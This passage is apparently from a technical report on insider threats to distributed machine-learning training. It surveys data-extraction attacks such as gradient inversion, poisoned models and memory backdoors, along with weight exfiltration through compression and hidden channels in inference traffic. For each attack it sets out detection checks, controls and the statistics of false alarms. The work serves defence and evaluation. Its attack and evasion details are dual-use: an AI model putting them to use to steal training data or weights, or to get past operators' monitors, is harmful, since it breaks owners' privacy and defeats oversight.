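Even a 4% false-alarm rate means about eight false alarms in 200 rounds, so if an insider attacks once, most alarms will still be false. That may be acceptable if the client only skips the round and asks for an explanation. Under the procedure, the client notifies the server, but if an insider controls the server, the client should notify someone else in the organisation.

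The checks remained accurate when only 30% of clients took part in each round, even though a client that had missed several rounds was comparing the new model with an old one. The loss check took 1.4 seconds for one image network and 3.1 seconds for a deeper one. The gradient check took longer because it calculates a separate gradient for every record, and it could need a lot of computation for a large language model. The attacks predate these checks, so an insider who knows the checks may be able to design an attack that passes them.

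### The warm-up test

An older gradient check looks at the new model alone and asks whether one record dominates. Its score, called D-SNR, is the largest value in any layer of

$$\frac{\max_i \|g_i\|}{\sum_i \|g_i\| - \max_i \|g_i\|}$$

where $g_i$ is record $i$'s gradient in that layer. If four records have gradients of length 9, 1, 1 and 1, the score is 9/3 = 3, above the usual alarm threshold of 1. Wang and Li tried the score on an attack that separates many records at once, and it stayed near zero because no single record dominated. SEER also passes this test, by design.

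They propose a short warm-up instead. Before normal training, the client takes five training steps on 128 of its records. After each step, it measures the average, the spread and the largest value of the weights and biases in the layers that attackers usually target. It also measures the outputs of some normalisation layers. It then compares each measurement $x$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the earlier ones:

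$$Z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If any score exceeds a threshold, the client sends no update that round. The warm-up took less than a second.

With so few earlier measurements, $\sigma$ can be tiny, and an honest model's highest score sometimes approached 4,000. The threshold therefore has to be far above what would normally count as extreme. The score for the average bias was about 98 billion under one attack that changes the final layer. In their main experiment, Wang and Li test only this attack, which D-SNR also detects, and they report no detection rate. The experiment doesn't show that the warm-up would catch SEER, the attack for which a new test is most needed.

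### Sending a client its own model back

An insider can expose a client without designing any weights. *Poison to Detect* (El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini, 2026) studies a server that calculates two averages each round. Most clients receive the proper average, but the targeted client receives one that contains only its own update. It therefore keeps training on its own records without correction from the other clients, and its model increasingly memorises those records.

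This made membership inference much easier. The attack's AUC rose from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.70 on handwritten digits, and from 0.75 to 0.97 on images of human tissue.

The checks on weights and losses would probably miss this attack, because the client receives a normally trained model that does well on its records. With plain averaging, the client could detect the attack by checking whether the model it receives is identical to the one it sent. But some servers adjust the average using information from earlier rounds, and El Mestari and colleagues explain that this makes the comparison unreliable.

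Their solution is for the client to put a harmless mark in its own update and see how much of it comes back. They tested three kinds of mark:

1. Wrong labels. The client deliberately mislabels some examples from its rarest class. It then measures how much less accurately the returned model reproduces the wrong labels than its own model did. If its own model reproduces 90% of them and the returned model 20%, the other clients have corrected the mistake. If the returned model still reproduces 88%, there may not have been any other clients in the average.
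2. A trigger. The client adds a small white patch to some images and gives them all one label. If the returned model still gives that label to most images with the patch, the client becomes suspicious.
3. A fingerprint. The client adds a secret pattern $s$, multiplied by a small number $\alpha$, to its update. It then measures how strongly the returned update $G$ contains the pattern by calculating $G \cdot s$. An equal average over five clients reduces the fingerprint to a fifth of its strength, while an average of one client leaves it intact.

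In the main test, the server targeted one client out of five. Each method caught at least 90% of the attacks on every dataset, usually in the first or second round. But the reported accuracy and recall imply very different false-alarm rates, if half of the test cases were honest:

| Honest cases flagged | Digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Photographs (CIFAR-100) | Human tissue | Satellite images |
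|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0% | 96% | 59% | 6% | 32% |
| Trigger | 80% | 16% | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Fingerprint | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A method that flags 96% of honest cases is almost useless, even if it never misses an attack. The trigger results depend heavily on the threshold. Using the best threshold for each dataset raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%, but a client would need honest rounds to find it.

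The fingerprint works best against this attack, but it works poorly when the server averages a small group of targeted clients, because the averaging dilutes each client's fingerprint. With three targets among seven clients, it failed on four of the five datasets. El Mestari and colleagues found that wrong labels were the most reliable method in that case.

These marks are a mild form of poisoning, so an operator that filters out unusual updates may flag a client that uses them to check on the operator. They had little effect on the shared model, whose accuracy fell by about two percentage points when ten of 20 clients each mislabelled 35% of their rarest class. The loss was negligible when they mislabelled 10%.

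Secure aggregation can prevent this attack. If the clients' random masks cancel only when the server adds up everyone's updates, an average that leaves some clients out is meaningless.

### Detecting a hijacked split-learning run

In split learning, an insider can alter the gradients that the server sends back to the client's layers. Over many steps, this can train those layers to preserve enough of the input for the server to reconstruct it from the activations.

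SplitGuard, a 2021 detector by Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, has the client occasionally send a batch with random labels. The gradients the server returns change noticeably if it is training the agreed classifier, but hardly at all if it is training the client's layers for reconstruction, because that training doesn't use the labels.

All three researchers later worked on SplitOut, which needs fewer hand-tuned settings. The client briefly trains the whole network on a small part of its data to learn what honest gradients look like. It then uses a standard outlier test to check whether the server's gradients are consistent with the honest ones.

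Fu and colleagues showed in 2023 that a server could evade SplitGuard, and noted that its false labels also interfere with honest training. SplitOut doesn't use false labels, but the client must be able to train the full network for a while, and many clients use split learning because they can't. Neither method detects a server that trains honestly but studies the activations it receives.

### How serious is gradient inversion?

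Wang and Li conclude that attacks using altered models "do not constitute a serious threat" to practical federated learning. They argue that hand-set weights are easy to see and that SEER depends on conditions that are becoming rare.

One condition is batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales each record's numbers using the average and spread of the whole batch. This lets SEER target "the darkest image in this batch", which normally describes exactly one image. Without batch normalisation, the attacker has to choose a fixed range of brightness in advance and hope that exactly one image falls within it. If each of $M$ images has a chance of $1/M$, the probability of this is

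$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^{M-1}$$

which approaches 0.37 for large batches. SEER manages more than 0.9.

The attack also requires the client to take only one local step before sending its update. If the client takes many, ordinary training gradually overwrites the altered weights.

The argument about local steps seems stronger. With a 37% chance per round, an insider would still have about a 99% chance of isolating at least one record in ten independent rounds, although isolating a record's gradient doesn't guarantee a good reconstruction. Batch normalisation is also still used, for example in training the popular object detector YOLOv8.

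In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues examined a server that follows the protocol and only studies the updates. They ran strong gradient-matching attacks on image classifiers and object detectors, and found that the attacks were unlikely to reconstruct training images from modern models in their standard configurations.

Small design choices greatly affected how much a model leaked. One version of the image network ResNet-18 leaked recognisable pictures, but another version with the same layers in a different order did not. Among five modern classifiers trained on full-size photographs, only Swin-T leaked part of an image, and adding a second image to the batch stopped the leak.

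A failed attack may mean that the gradient contains too little information, or only that the attacker's search got stuck. To tell these apart, Valadi and colleagues moved in small steps from random noise $x_0$ to the true image $x^*$:

$$x(a) = (1-a)\,x_0 + a\,x^*, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1$$

At each step of the attack, researchers checked whether moving towards the true image improved the gradient match more than any of ten random moves of the same size. For three object detectors in normal training, a random move did better 88% to 97% of the time, so the gradient match gave the search almost no guidance. An operator could use this test to assess a model before a run, with roughly a tenth of the computation of one attack. The test doesn't yet work on full-size photographs, where random moves never did better, even for models that resisted the attack.

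The study also used only one target image per setting and excluded attackers who know what the clients' images generally look like. Its conclusions don't cover the small networks and low-resolution images common in medical work. It didn't test attacks on text or methods that solve for the images directly, such as the one by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi.

Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, reach a much more worrying result. By altering the model over several rounds, their server recovered all 2,048 records in a client's set of census income data within 11 rounds, and could confirm which reconstructions were correct. The differences between the three papers come largely from their assumptions:

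| Work | What the server does | Data and model | Client's training | Does the client check the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Li | Alters the model | Mainly image classifiers | Many local steps, usually without batch normalisation | Yes |
| Valadi and colleagues | Follows the protocol | Image classifiers and object detectors | One step, usually on one image | It would find nothing, because the model is genuine |
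| Diana and colleagues | Alters the model | Mostly tables of records, with small fully connected networks | In the main tests, one step on all the client's data | No |

The results can therefore all be correct. The attack by Diana and colleagues gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights, which is one of the patterns that Carletti and colleagues' weight check is meant to detect. The attack would probably fail against a client that ran the check, but nobody appears to have tested this.

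These assumptions matter in practice. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The data protection authority concluded that the model weights might expose sensitive information, and the project was not extended. The data were tables, so evidence about photographs gives such a project little reassurance. Running several local training steps and checking every incoming model would probably protect it better.

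### Training code with a hidden second task

An insider who controls the training code doesn't need to reconstruct anything from gradients. The code can train the model to do its normal job and, at the same time, to store records. In general terms, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{job}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{hidden}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hidden}}$ is small if the model can reproduce record number $i$ when given the number $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. Ordinary memorisation is accidental and patchy, but here the attacker chooses the records and can ask for them one by one.

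This method suits an insider who is allowed to take a trained model, but not the data, out of a secure environment. In federated learning, someone who supplies the clients' training code could make each client's model store some of that client's records.

*Transpose Attack* (Amit, Levy and Mirsky, 2023) hid a second task in a network that performs it when run backwards. A layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 10 does so with a table of weights. Transposing the table, which means swapping its rows and columns, lets the same weights turn 10 numbers into 1,000. The network classifies images when run forwards and produces them when run backwards. An inspector who tests only the classifier sees a normal design and normal answers.

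One small network stored all 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. A larger one stored more than 21,000 photographs of faces at good quality. The stolen faces were also useful as training data. A new model trained on them scored 64.3% at recognising facial attributes, compared with 65.6% for one trained on the originals. Colour photographs of varied objects were harder to store, and the models kept about 5,000 recognisable ones.

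The attacker needs the weights to run the network backwards, but *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (Luzon, Amit and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that works without them. The tampered code trains a model to recognise special inputs that contain an index, and to answer each one with a piece of a stored record. The attacker can then retrieve the data by querying the model after its release.

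Storing 5,000 photographs lowered one classifier's accuracy from 71.4% to 62.2%, a large drop that someone who didn't know what accuracy to expect might accept. A model that outlines regions in brain scans stored its entire dataset of about 3,000 images, and its performance fell by only 4.2%. Luzon and colleagues also report extracting thousands of training texts from a language model, using one query per text.

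### Testing a finished model for stored data

Amit and colleagues propose running a suspect model backwards before it leaves the secure environment. The inspector starts with a random input $e$ and repeatedly adjusts it to make the backward output $f'(e)$ as similar as possible to the average training image $\bar{x}$:

$$e \leftarrow e - \eta\, \nabla_e \left\| f'(e) - \bar{x} \right\|^2$$

If the network has learned to produce images backwards, the search soon finds a close match. In an ordinary network, the backward direction has learned nothing, and the remaining error stays high. The paper tells the inspector to flag scores above a threshold, but its results show that a low error is the sign of tampering:

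| Model | Average error, honest | Average error, tampered |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| Digits, convolutional | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Photographs, transformer | 0.226 | 0.002 |
| Faces, transformer | 3.596 | 0.002 |

In 20 trials with each version, the scores separated honest from tampered models perfectly in four of the five cases, and the AUC was 0.95 for the fully connected model. The honest models' errors ranged from 0.015 to 3.596, so an inspector needs a separate threshold for each design.

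The test also assumes that the model stores many records and that the hidden task runs backwards, so it may not find memory backdoors, which run forwards. To detect those, Luzon and colleagues suggest looking for queries with unusual entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are), but they expect attackers to develop less obvious triggers.

Stored data is difficult to remove without looking for it first. A tiny amount of random noise destroys files hidden in the last digits of the weights, but the transposed images survived much more noise. Noise strong enough to remove them severely damaged the classifier. Extra training on the normal task helped only with convolutional networks.

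### Checking the code and re-running the training

Amit and colleagues consider the most effective protection to be reading the training code before it runs. A second training step on the same weights, or an extra term in the loss, is visible in the source code. But legitimate code sometimes trains the same weights several times per batch, and an attacker can disguise the purpose of a function. Reviewing every user's code also takes skilled reviewers a lot of time.

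The training machines may also run something other than the source code a reviewer approved. Amit and colleagues describe attackers who tamper with the software libraries that the training code uses. The operator can address this with reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces the same program, byte for byte. Two teams build the program separately and compare hashes, and the training machines run only a program with the matching hash. The build has to include the libraries, or someone could swap them afterwards.

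To check that the approved program really produced the model, the operator can re-run part of the training:

1. The system divides the run into segments, for example of 100 steps each. At the start of each segment, it saves the weights, the optimiser's other stored values, the order of the batches and the random seeds.
2. It immediately sends a hash of each saved state to a log that the training staff can't edit.
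3. After the run, a reviewer with no role in the training chooses segments at random and repeats them with the approved program.
4. The reviewer compares the resulting weights with the next saved state.

If the tampering affected 5% of the segments, repeating 90 segments chosen at random would have about a 1% chance of missing it. In a run of 1,000 segments, those checks would repeat 9% of the computation. The transpose attack's training procedure adds a hidden step after every normal one, so repeating any segment should reveal it.

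The comparison has to allow for small numerical differences. CPU and GPU results sometimes differed widely in the challenge-response audit, so the reviewer should use the same kind of hardware as the original run. Storage is also a burden, since a thousand saved states of a 7-billion-parameter model need 14 TB for the weights alone, at 16 bits per number.

Re-running shows only that the approved code and data produced the model. If the reviewer overlooked a hidden task in the approved code, the second run will reproduce it. The same is true of manipulated training data, which Luzon and colleagues say can also plant a memory backdoor. Attestation has this weakness too, because the hardware will certify tampered code if the operator approved that version.

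In a federation, the operator can't repeat the clients' training because it doesn't have their records. Each client would have to re-run its own segments, or use attested training to show which program ran.

### Making the checks internal controls

The operator can, however, repeat its own part of the work in full. In federated averaging, the server only calculates a weighted average, which takes very little time compared with training. A second machine, run by different staff, can receive the same updates, calculate the average and sign the new model only if the results match. Clients then refuse any model without a valid signature. This would expose hand-altered weights and averages that leave clients out.

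The second machine should delete the updates after each round, because stored updates give insiders another source of private data. If the run uses secure aggregation, the machine can work from the sum of the updates and the list of clients included in it.

The operator can also publish the hash of each round's model. In the tests by Carletti and colleagues, the server sent altered models only to selected clients. A client that received an altered model would notice that its hash didn't match the published hash. This check would work even if clients can't contact each other, as El Mestari and colleagues assume.

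| Control | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A second machine recalculates and signs each average | Altered weights; averages that leave clients out | Tampered code that clients run |
| Published hashes | Different models for different clients | An altered model that goes to everyone |
| Weight, loss and gradient checks before release | Known kinds of altered model | Attacks designed to pass them |
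| Code review and reproducible builds | Hidden tasks in the source; swapped programs and libraries | Well-disguised code; manipulated data |
| Re-running random segments | Training that departed from the approved program | Tampering in the approved code or data |
| The backward test before a model leaves | Images stored by the transpose attack | Other hidden tasks |

The operator would run the loss and gradient checks on held-out data, which may not resemble every client's records, so clients should still run their own checks.

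An engineer who can change the training code, approve the change and edit the log can get past most of the controls in the table. The operator should divide these powers between people who don't report to each other, and send clients' alarms to someone who doesn't run the training server.

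## Detecting theft of the model weights

An insider can steal the model without tampering with the training, by copying a checkpoint and getting it out of the building or off the network. In a central cluster, the operator's main advantage is that a checkpoint is very large, so sending it out takes either a long time or a conspicuous amount of bandwidth. This advantage can disappear when a run is spread over many owners, because the participants receive the weights as part of the training.

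### How long a copy takes

The time needed to send a model over a network is the model's size divided by the transfer rate. A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 1 TB. Copying it takes about 28 hours at 10 MB/s and about 116 days at 100 kB/s. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, expects the largest models to keep growing, which makes theft easier to monitor or prevent.

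An operator can limit how fast data may leave the cluster, which slows a thief down even if every alarm fails. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) distinguishes leaks that finish before anyone can react, leaks that take days or weeks, and leaks so slow that the model may have lost its value by the end. A low enough limit turns the fast kind into one of the slower kinds.

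The limit on outgoing data has to apply to the cluster's combined rate. If a thief controls 10,000 servers and each may send 100 kB/s, together they can send 1 TB in about 17 minutes.

The limit also caps how much a thief can take before the operator notices. At 100 kB/s, at most 8.64 GB can leave in a day. If the operator takes ten days to notice, the thief has less than 9% of the 1 TB model, and part of a model is probably worth far less than the whole.

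### Compression and normal traffic

A thief can compress the model before sending it. Companies also compress their models, but they need the compressed version to run efficiently, while a thief can accept one that won't run until it has been repaired, even if the repair takes time and computation. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tests how much smaller a model can get under these conditions.

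Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model with 16 bits per parameter, scored 56.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%. After compression to 1.15 bits per parameter and some retraining, it still scored 54.9%. At 0.58 bits it scored 48.4%.

A larger model, Qwen2-7B, fared worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits, although Brown and colleagues retrained it on only a twentieth as much text. They also suggest that compression by 100 times or more may be possible. They base this on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, but they didn't test what the compressed model could still do.

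For the trillion-parameter model, compression would have this effect:

| Bits per parameter | Size | Time at 10 MB/s | Time at 100 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (no further compression) | 1 TB | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 4 hours | 17 days |
| 0.1 (speculative) | 12.5 GB | 21 minutes | 35 hours |

To make the 144 GB version take 116 days, the operator would have to lower the limit from 100 to about 14 kB/s.

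Whether it can do so depends on how much data the cluster normally sends. A training cluster in one place may need to send out little more than logs and test results. A model that serves the public sends far more, and a thief can hide stolen data in its answers. Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days this would take as

$$T = \frac{M c}{E N s}$$

Here $M$ is the model's size in bits and $c$ is the fraction left after compression. $E$ is the number of bits each user receives per day, $N$ is the number of accounts the thief controls, and $s$ is the share of traffic that can carry hidden data.

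These estimates assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, 200,000 accounts and $s = 0.1$. If each user receives only text, about ten pages a day, the theft takes 6,000 days without compression and 188 days if the weights are compressed to 1/32 of their size. If each user also receives one image a day, it takes 118 days without compression and less than four days with it.

They also assume that the operator has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, so a theft lasting $T$ days goes undetected with probability $0.999^T$. For the text-only service, compression raises this probability from 0.2% to 83%. But the 0.1% figure is a guess, and it doesn't depend on how much data the thief sends.

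To reduce $s$, Rinberg and colleagues propose checking answers by replaying the prompts on a trusted machine. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the machine can process all the words at once. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculate that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic without being detected. If a service sends out 1 TB a day, stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of one.

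The paper gives the false-alarm rate for this result as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, so the actual rate is unclear. A rate for single words is also a poor guide to how often an operator would get an alarm. The rule that kept raising false alarms on normal traffic in the tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues came from the paper's method.

### What the operator monitors

**Outbound volume.** Suppose a training cluster normally sends 2 GB a day, with a standard deviation of 0.5 GB. A leak of 20 kB/s adds 1.7 GB a day, or about 3.5 standard deviations. The operator should notice this within days, whereas the thief would need 83 days to send even the 144 GB version. If the cluster normally sends 1 TB a day, with a standard deviation of 50 GB, the same leak adds only 0.03 standard deviations, which is too small even for a sequential test to detect in time.

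The operator benefits from knowing what each outgoing connection is for. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that introducing limits on outgoing data forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, and that this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

**Checkpoint access.** A thief has to read the weights before sending them, so an alarm triggered by the read can go off before any data has left. The operator can log which account read which checkpoint, how many bytes it read and which job it was running. A training job writes checkpoints regularly but usually reads one only when it restarts. An engineer's account reading a whole checkpoint outside any scheduled job warrants immediate investigation.

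This works best if such reads are rare. RAND points out that most people who use the weights don't need to read all of them freely, so an operator can give those people an interface that makes copying difficult.

A thief who compresses a large model needs computation and storage, which the operator might notice. Brown and colleagues warn that large variations in load on servers that answer users could hide this extra work. An unexplained job should be easier to spot on a training cluster with a fixed schedule. If the machines run only approved programs, the operator can also investigate every attempt to run something else.

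**Two-person approval.** In Anthropic's system, an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. This prevents some thefts and helps detect others, because any read without a matching approval is suspicious. The system fails if the two people collude or the second approves requests without checking them.

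Ordinary data-centre standards may not require operators to watch for signs of weight theft. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists several gaps in these standards, including that they do not define weights and checkpoints as critical data and have no common vocabulary for events such as weight theft.

### Which controls exist, and what shows that they work

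Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic counts more than 100 controls, including the approval system, central logging, automatic alerts and decoy systems that attract intruders. It called its limits on outbound data "preliminary" and hoped eventually to make them low enough that a thief would find it very hard to finish copying the weights before being caught.

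The company says outside experts carry out simulated attacks on its systems. But its report contains no results from these attacks and no figure for the bandwidth limit, so a reader can't work out how long a theft would take.

The standard also excludes the insiders who matter most here. It covers "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people without access to systems that process the weights, but not "sophisticated" insiders, who include anyone who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access. An engineer on the training team could easily be a sophisticated insider. The two-person rule may still stop that engineer, but Anthropic didn't claim that its standard protects against them.

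The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that includes security staff from AI companies, aims for a higher level of security. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that RAND defined in 2024, and means protection that could plausibly stop the most capable states. The Task Force's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), would keep the weights in isolated "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single building, and use hardware to limit the data that can leave. It would also require two people to authorise critical operations on the weights.

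The draft leaves each organisation to choose a limit that makes theft of its own model too slow. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave.

That condition is a serious problem for training across several sites. An uncompressed update contains one number per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model produces an update of about 1 TB at one byte per number. A daily limit high enough to let one such update through would also let through a full copy of the model. The draft says that distributed training may prove infeasible under its rules. As a speculative alternative, it suggests that staff could carry the gradients between sites once a day on encrypted drives.

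RAND has since published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a design for buildings that run finished models and use links that carry data in only one direction. It recommends such buildings for national security and emergency services. RAND considers the technology ready, but the limits on connections, software and physical access make the design unsuitable for most commercial services.

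| Document | Status | Outbound control | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In use in May 2025 | "Preliminary" limits, no figure given | Describes simulated attacks but gives no results |
| Thiergart and colleagues | First draft, March 2026 | Hardware limit that each organisation sets | Arithmetic; asks for theft tests but sets no schedule for them |
| RAND | Design, August 2026 | One-way links | Relies on proven components; RAND recommends building prototypes |

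The arithmetic is good evidence that a properly enforced limit slows theft over the network. It doesn't show that an operator would notice the theft in the time gained, and it doesn't apply to someone who carries the weights out on a drive.

### A convicted insider

In March 2024, the US Department of Justice announced the indictment of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Prosecutors alleged that Ding had uploaded more than 500 confidential files from Google's network to a personal account over about a year, starting in May 2022. The files described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its AI models. According to the indictment, Google discovered the uploads only months after they ended. A federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

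Ding took technical documents, not weights. At 100 kB/s, a 1 TB model takes 116 days to transfer, but 500 files take less than an hour and a half if they average 1 MB each, so a bandwidth limit would hardly have slowed this theft. To detect it, the operator would have had to notice who was opening the files and where the files were going.

A trained model's size helps protect it from theft, but doesn't protect the knowledge of how to train another one. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can give away a valuable training method, and lists 44 ways such knowledge can leak.

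### When participants already hold the weights

Clients in ordinary federated learning already have the full model, and the operator can't tell whether a client later deletes its copy, keeps it or sells it. A bandwidth limit doesn't help, because the thief gets the model through the same transfer that training requires.

Splitting the model into shards makes theft harder, but a thief's downloads still look normal. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* (Snewin) describes a public run in which more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model over the internet. Each machine that joined had to download the current state of its block from another machine, about 2.4 GB per layer. At 80 Mbit/s, the slow end of the run's connections, one layer takes four minutes.

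Machines also dropped out constantly, and one that took more than five rounds to download its block had to rejoin and start again. A thief who left and rejoined to collect different blocks could easily look like someone with a bad connection. The operator could count how many blocks each participant has held, but only if it can recognise someone who returns under a new name. The run had only a weak check that participants were using the right code.

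### Unextractable Protocol Models

Long and colleagues, also at Pluralis, try to make the collected blocks useless. Their Unextractable Protocol Models keep changing the weights in every block without changing the whole model's answers.

Take two neighbouring blocks. Let $V$ be the last table of weights in the first block and $U$ the first table in the second. At regular intervals, the first block's machine generates a random invertible matrix $T$ and sends it and its inverse to the next machine. The two machines then change their weights:

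$$V \leftarrow VT, \qquad U \leftarrow T^{-1}U$$

The changes cancel when data passes through both blocks, because $VT\,T^{-1}U = VU$. With single numbers in place of matrices, three changes might look like this:

| Time | $T$ | $V$ | $U$ | $V \times U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 30 | 0.4 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 15 | 0.8 | 12 |

A thief who copies the first block at time 1 and the second at time 3 gets 6 and 0.8, which multiply to 4.8 instead of 12. To correct the product, the thief needs the combined transform applied between the two copies, 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. Someone who was present only at times 1 and 3 knows the 0.5 but not the 5. In a real model, the unknown transform is a random matrix with thousands of rows and columns.

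A participant that holds blocks at two consecutive times knows the transform between them, so newcomers must wait two intervals before joining. Transformers, the usual design for language models, have an extra safeguard because their shortcut connections make some weights in every block depend on the transforms at both ends. A thief therefore needs all the blocks from within three consecutive intervals. Without such connections, the thief could match the blocks one pair at a time, which is much easier over a long run.

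The method adds little overhead. Changing the weights every 100 training steps added 1.6% to the training time and less than 1% to memory use. For a finished model, changing them every 30 seconds added about 3% to the response time, 0.1% to the traffic and 10% to memory use. After 10,000 changes, two small language models predicted text as well as before, although at lower numerical precision this required keeping a more precise copy of the weights on disk. Training worked normally when the optimiser was compatible and the transforms only rotated or reflected the data.

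To test the protection, Long and colleagues assembled Llama 3.2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, from blocks taken at different times. The assembled model predicted text about as badly as one with random weights. Retraining it to a useful level took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a new model from scratch, so a thief would save up to 40%. For a very large model, that would save a lot of money but still leave an enormous bill. No test used a model of that size.

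Other attacks may do better. Long and colleagues describe one that uses the data passing between blocks, but argue that simple precautions make it impractical. Brown and colleagues partly defeated a related defence that keeps changing the weights of a finished model. They recovered working weights for one layer, but found the whole model much harder to recover.

The protection also depends on how many machines the thief and any partners control. Suppose they hold a share $p$ of all the machines, and the model has $S$ blocks with $R$ copies of each. If the system assigns machines at random in every interval, the chance of getting every block within three consecutive intervals is

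$$\left(1 - (1-p)^{3R}\right)^S$$

For 20 blocks with ten copies of each, the chances of success at some point in 1,000 intervals are roughly:

| Share of machines | Without transforms | With transforms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Nearly certain | 1 in 500 million |
| 5% | Nearly certain | Over 99% |
| 10% | Nearly certain | Nearly certain |

In this example, a group with 5% of the machines would probably succeed, even though Long and colleagues say that their security depends on most participants being honest. The calculation is pessimistic because a real system can keep machines in the same place instead of reassigning them, but it also optimistically assumes that participants discard old transforms, which nobody can check. Long and colleagues assume that any group of thieves is much smaller than 5%, and give $3pR = 0.2$ as a reasonably safe value. With ten copies of each block, that means less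 than 0.7% of the machines.

The paper tests the system only in simulations on one machine and doesn't examine side channels. It also acknowledges that if nobody can assemble the model, nobody can inspect its weights or disable it, which is a drawback for safety.

Unextractable Protocol Models prevent theft but do not detect it. A participant can save every block it receives without triggering an alert, and if a group managed to assemble the model, the operator might not find out until a copy appeared elsewhere.

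## What an alarm proves and how the source is identified

When a detector does raise an alarm during a run, the client it names is usually innocent. Extraction is rare, while honest clients give the detector thousands of chances to make a mistake. Suppose 50 clients take part in all 1,000 rounds of a run, and the operator's check wrongly flags an honest client 0.1% of the time. Over 50,000 checks, that produces about 50 false alarms. Suppose also that one client extracts data in a single round, and the check has a 90% chance of catching it. The share of alarms that are true is then about

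$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 50} \approx 1.8\%$$

Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy, and Stefan Axelsson warned about it in computer security in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) gives a larger example, in which a network receives 2.5 TB a day and a tool wrongly flags 0.37% of the data packets. The tool raises about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If one analyst can check 12 an hour, the network needs about 37,000 analysts on every shift.

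At five minutes each, one analyst could check the federation's 50 false alarms in about four hours. But five minutes is rarely enough to find out whether a hospital has stolen data, and wrongly accusing a partner does more harm than inspecting a harmless packet.

### Repeated flags and independent checks

More evidence can change these odds quickly. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{extraction}]}{\Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{honest}]}$$

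In the example, the odds of extraction before the alarm are 1 to 50,000. The alarm multiplies them by 0.9/0.001 = 900, but they are still only about 1 to 56. If a second, independent check is equally accurate and also flags the client in that round, the odds rise by another factor of 900 to about 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

Flags from different rounds also add up. An honest client gets one flag on average over the run and has a 0.06% chance of getting six or more. Among 50 honest clients, there is about a 3% chance that at least one gets that many. A client that extracts data in ten rounds would get about nine flags. If the operator knows that one client is doing this, a client with six or more flags has about a 97% chance of being guilty. If only one run in twenty contains such a client, that chance falls to 63%.

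These calculations assume that the checks' errors are independent. If the second check also flags half of the honest clients that the first one wrongly flags, the operator gets 25 false double alarms, and only about 3% of double alarms are true.

This can easily happen with unusual but honest data. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested robust aggregation rules on a heart-disease dataset from four hospitals. Every rule that could work with so few hospitals reduced the influence of the Swiss hospital, which had only 30 training patients and sent the most unusual updates. A hospital like this could be flagged dozens of times for the same innocent reason.

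Some training methods also make honest clients look suspicious. *FUSE* (2026) examines training that gives extra weight to clients with high losses, so that the model doesn't neglect them. These clients send larger updates, and the server can't distinguish them from malicious ones by size alone. Two checks that react to size would therefore make the same mistake. An operator learns more by combining a check on updates with the challenge-response audit, because the correct answer to the audit doesn't depend on the client's data.

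The operator can also limit the share of accusations that are wrong. Setting a false-alarm interval for each client limits only the average number of false alarms. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes methods that control the false discovery rate instead:

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{all alarms}}\right]$$

The ratio counts as zero if there are no alarms. If every client is honest, every alarm is false, so a limit of 10% means the chance of any alarm during the run can't exceed 10%. This strictness can cause long delays when misbehaviour starts late, because the threshold rises during the run.

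### Three claims an alarm might support

An operator might want to say that something changed, that a particular client deviated from its instructions, or that this client extracted data. Each claim needs different evidence:

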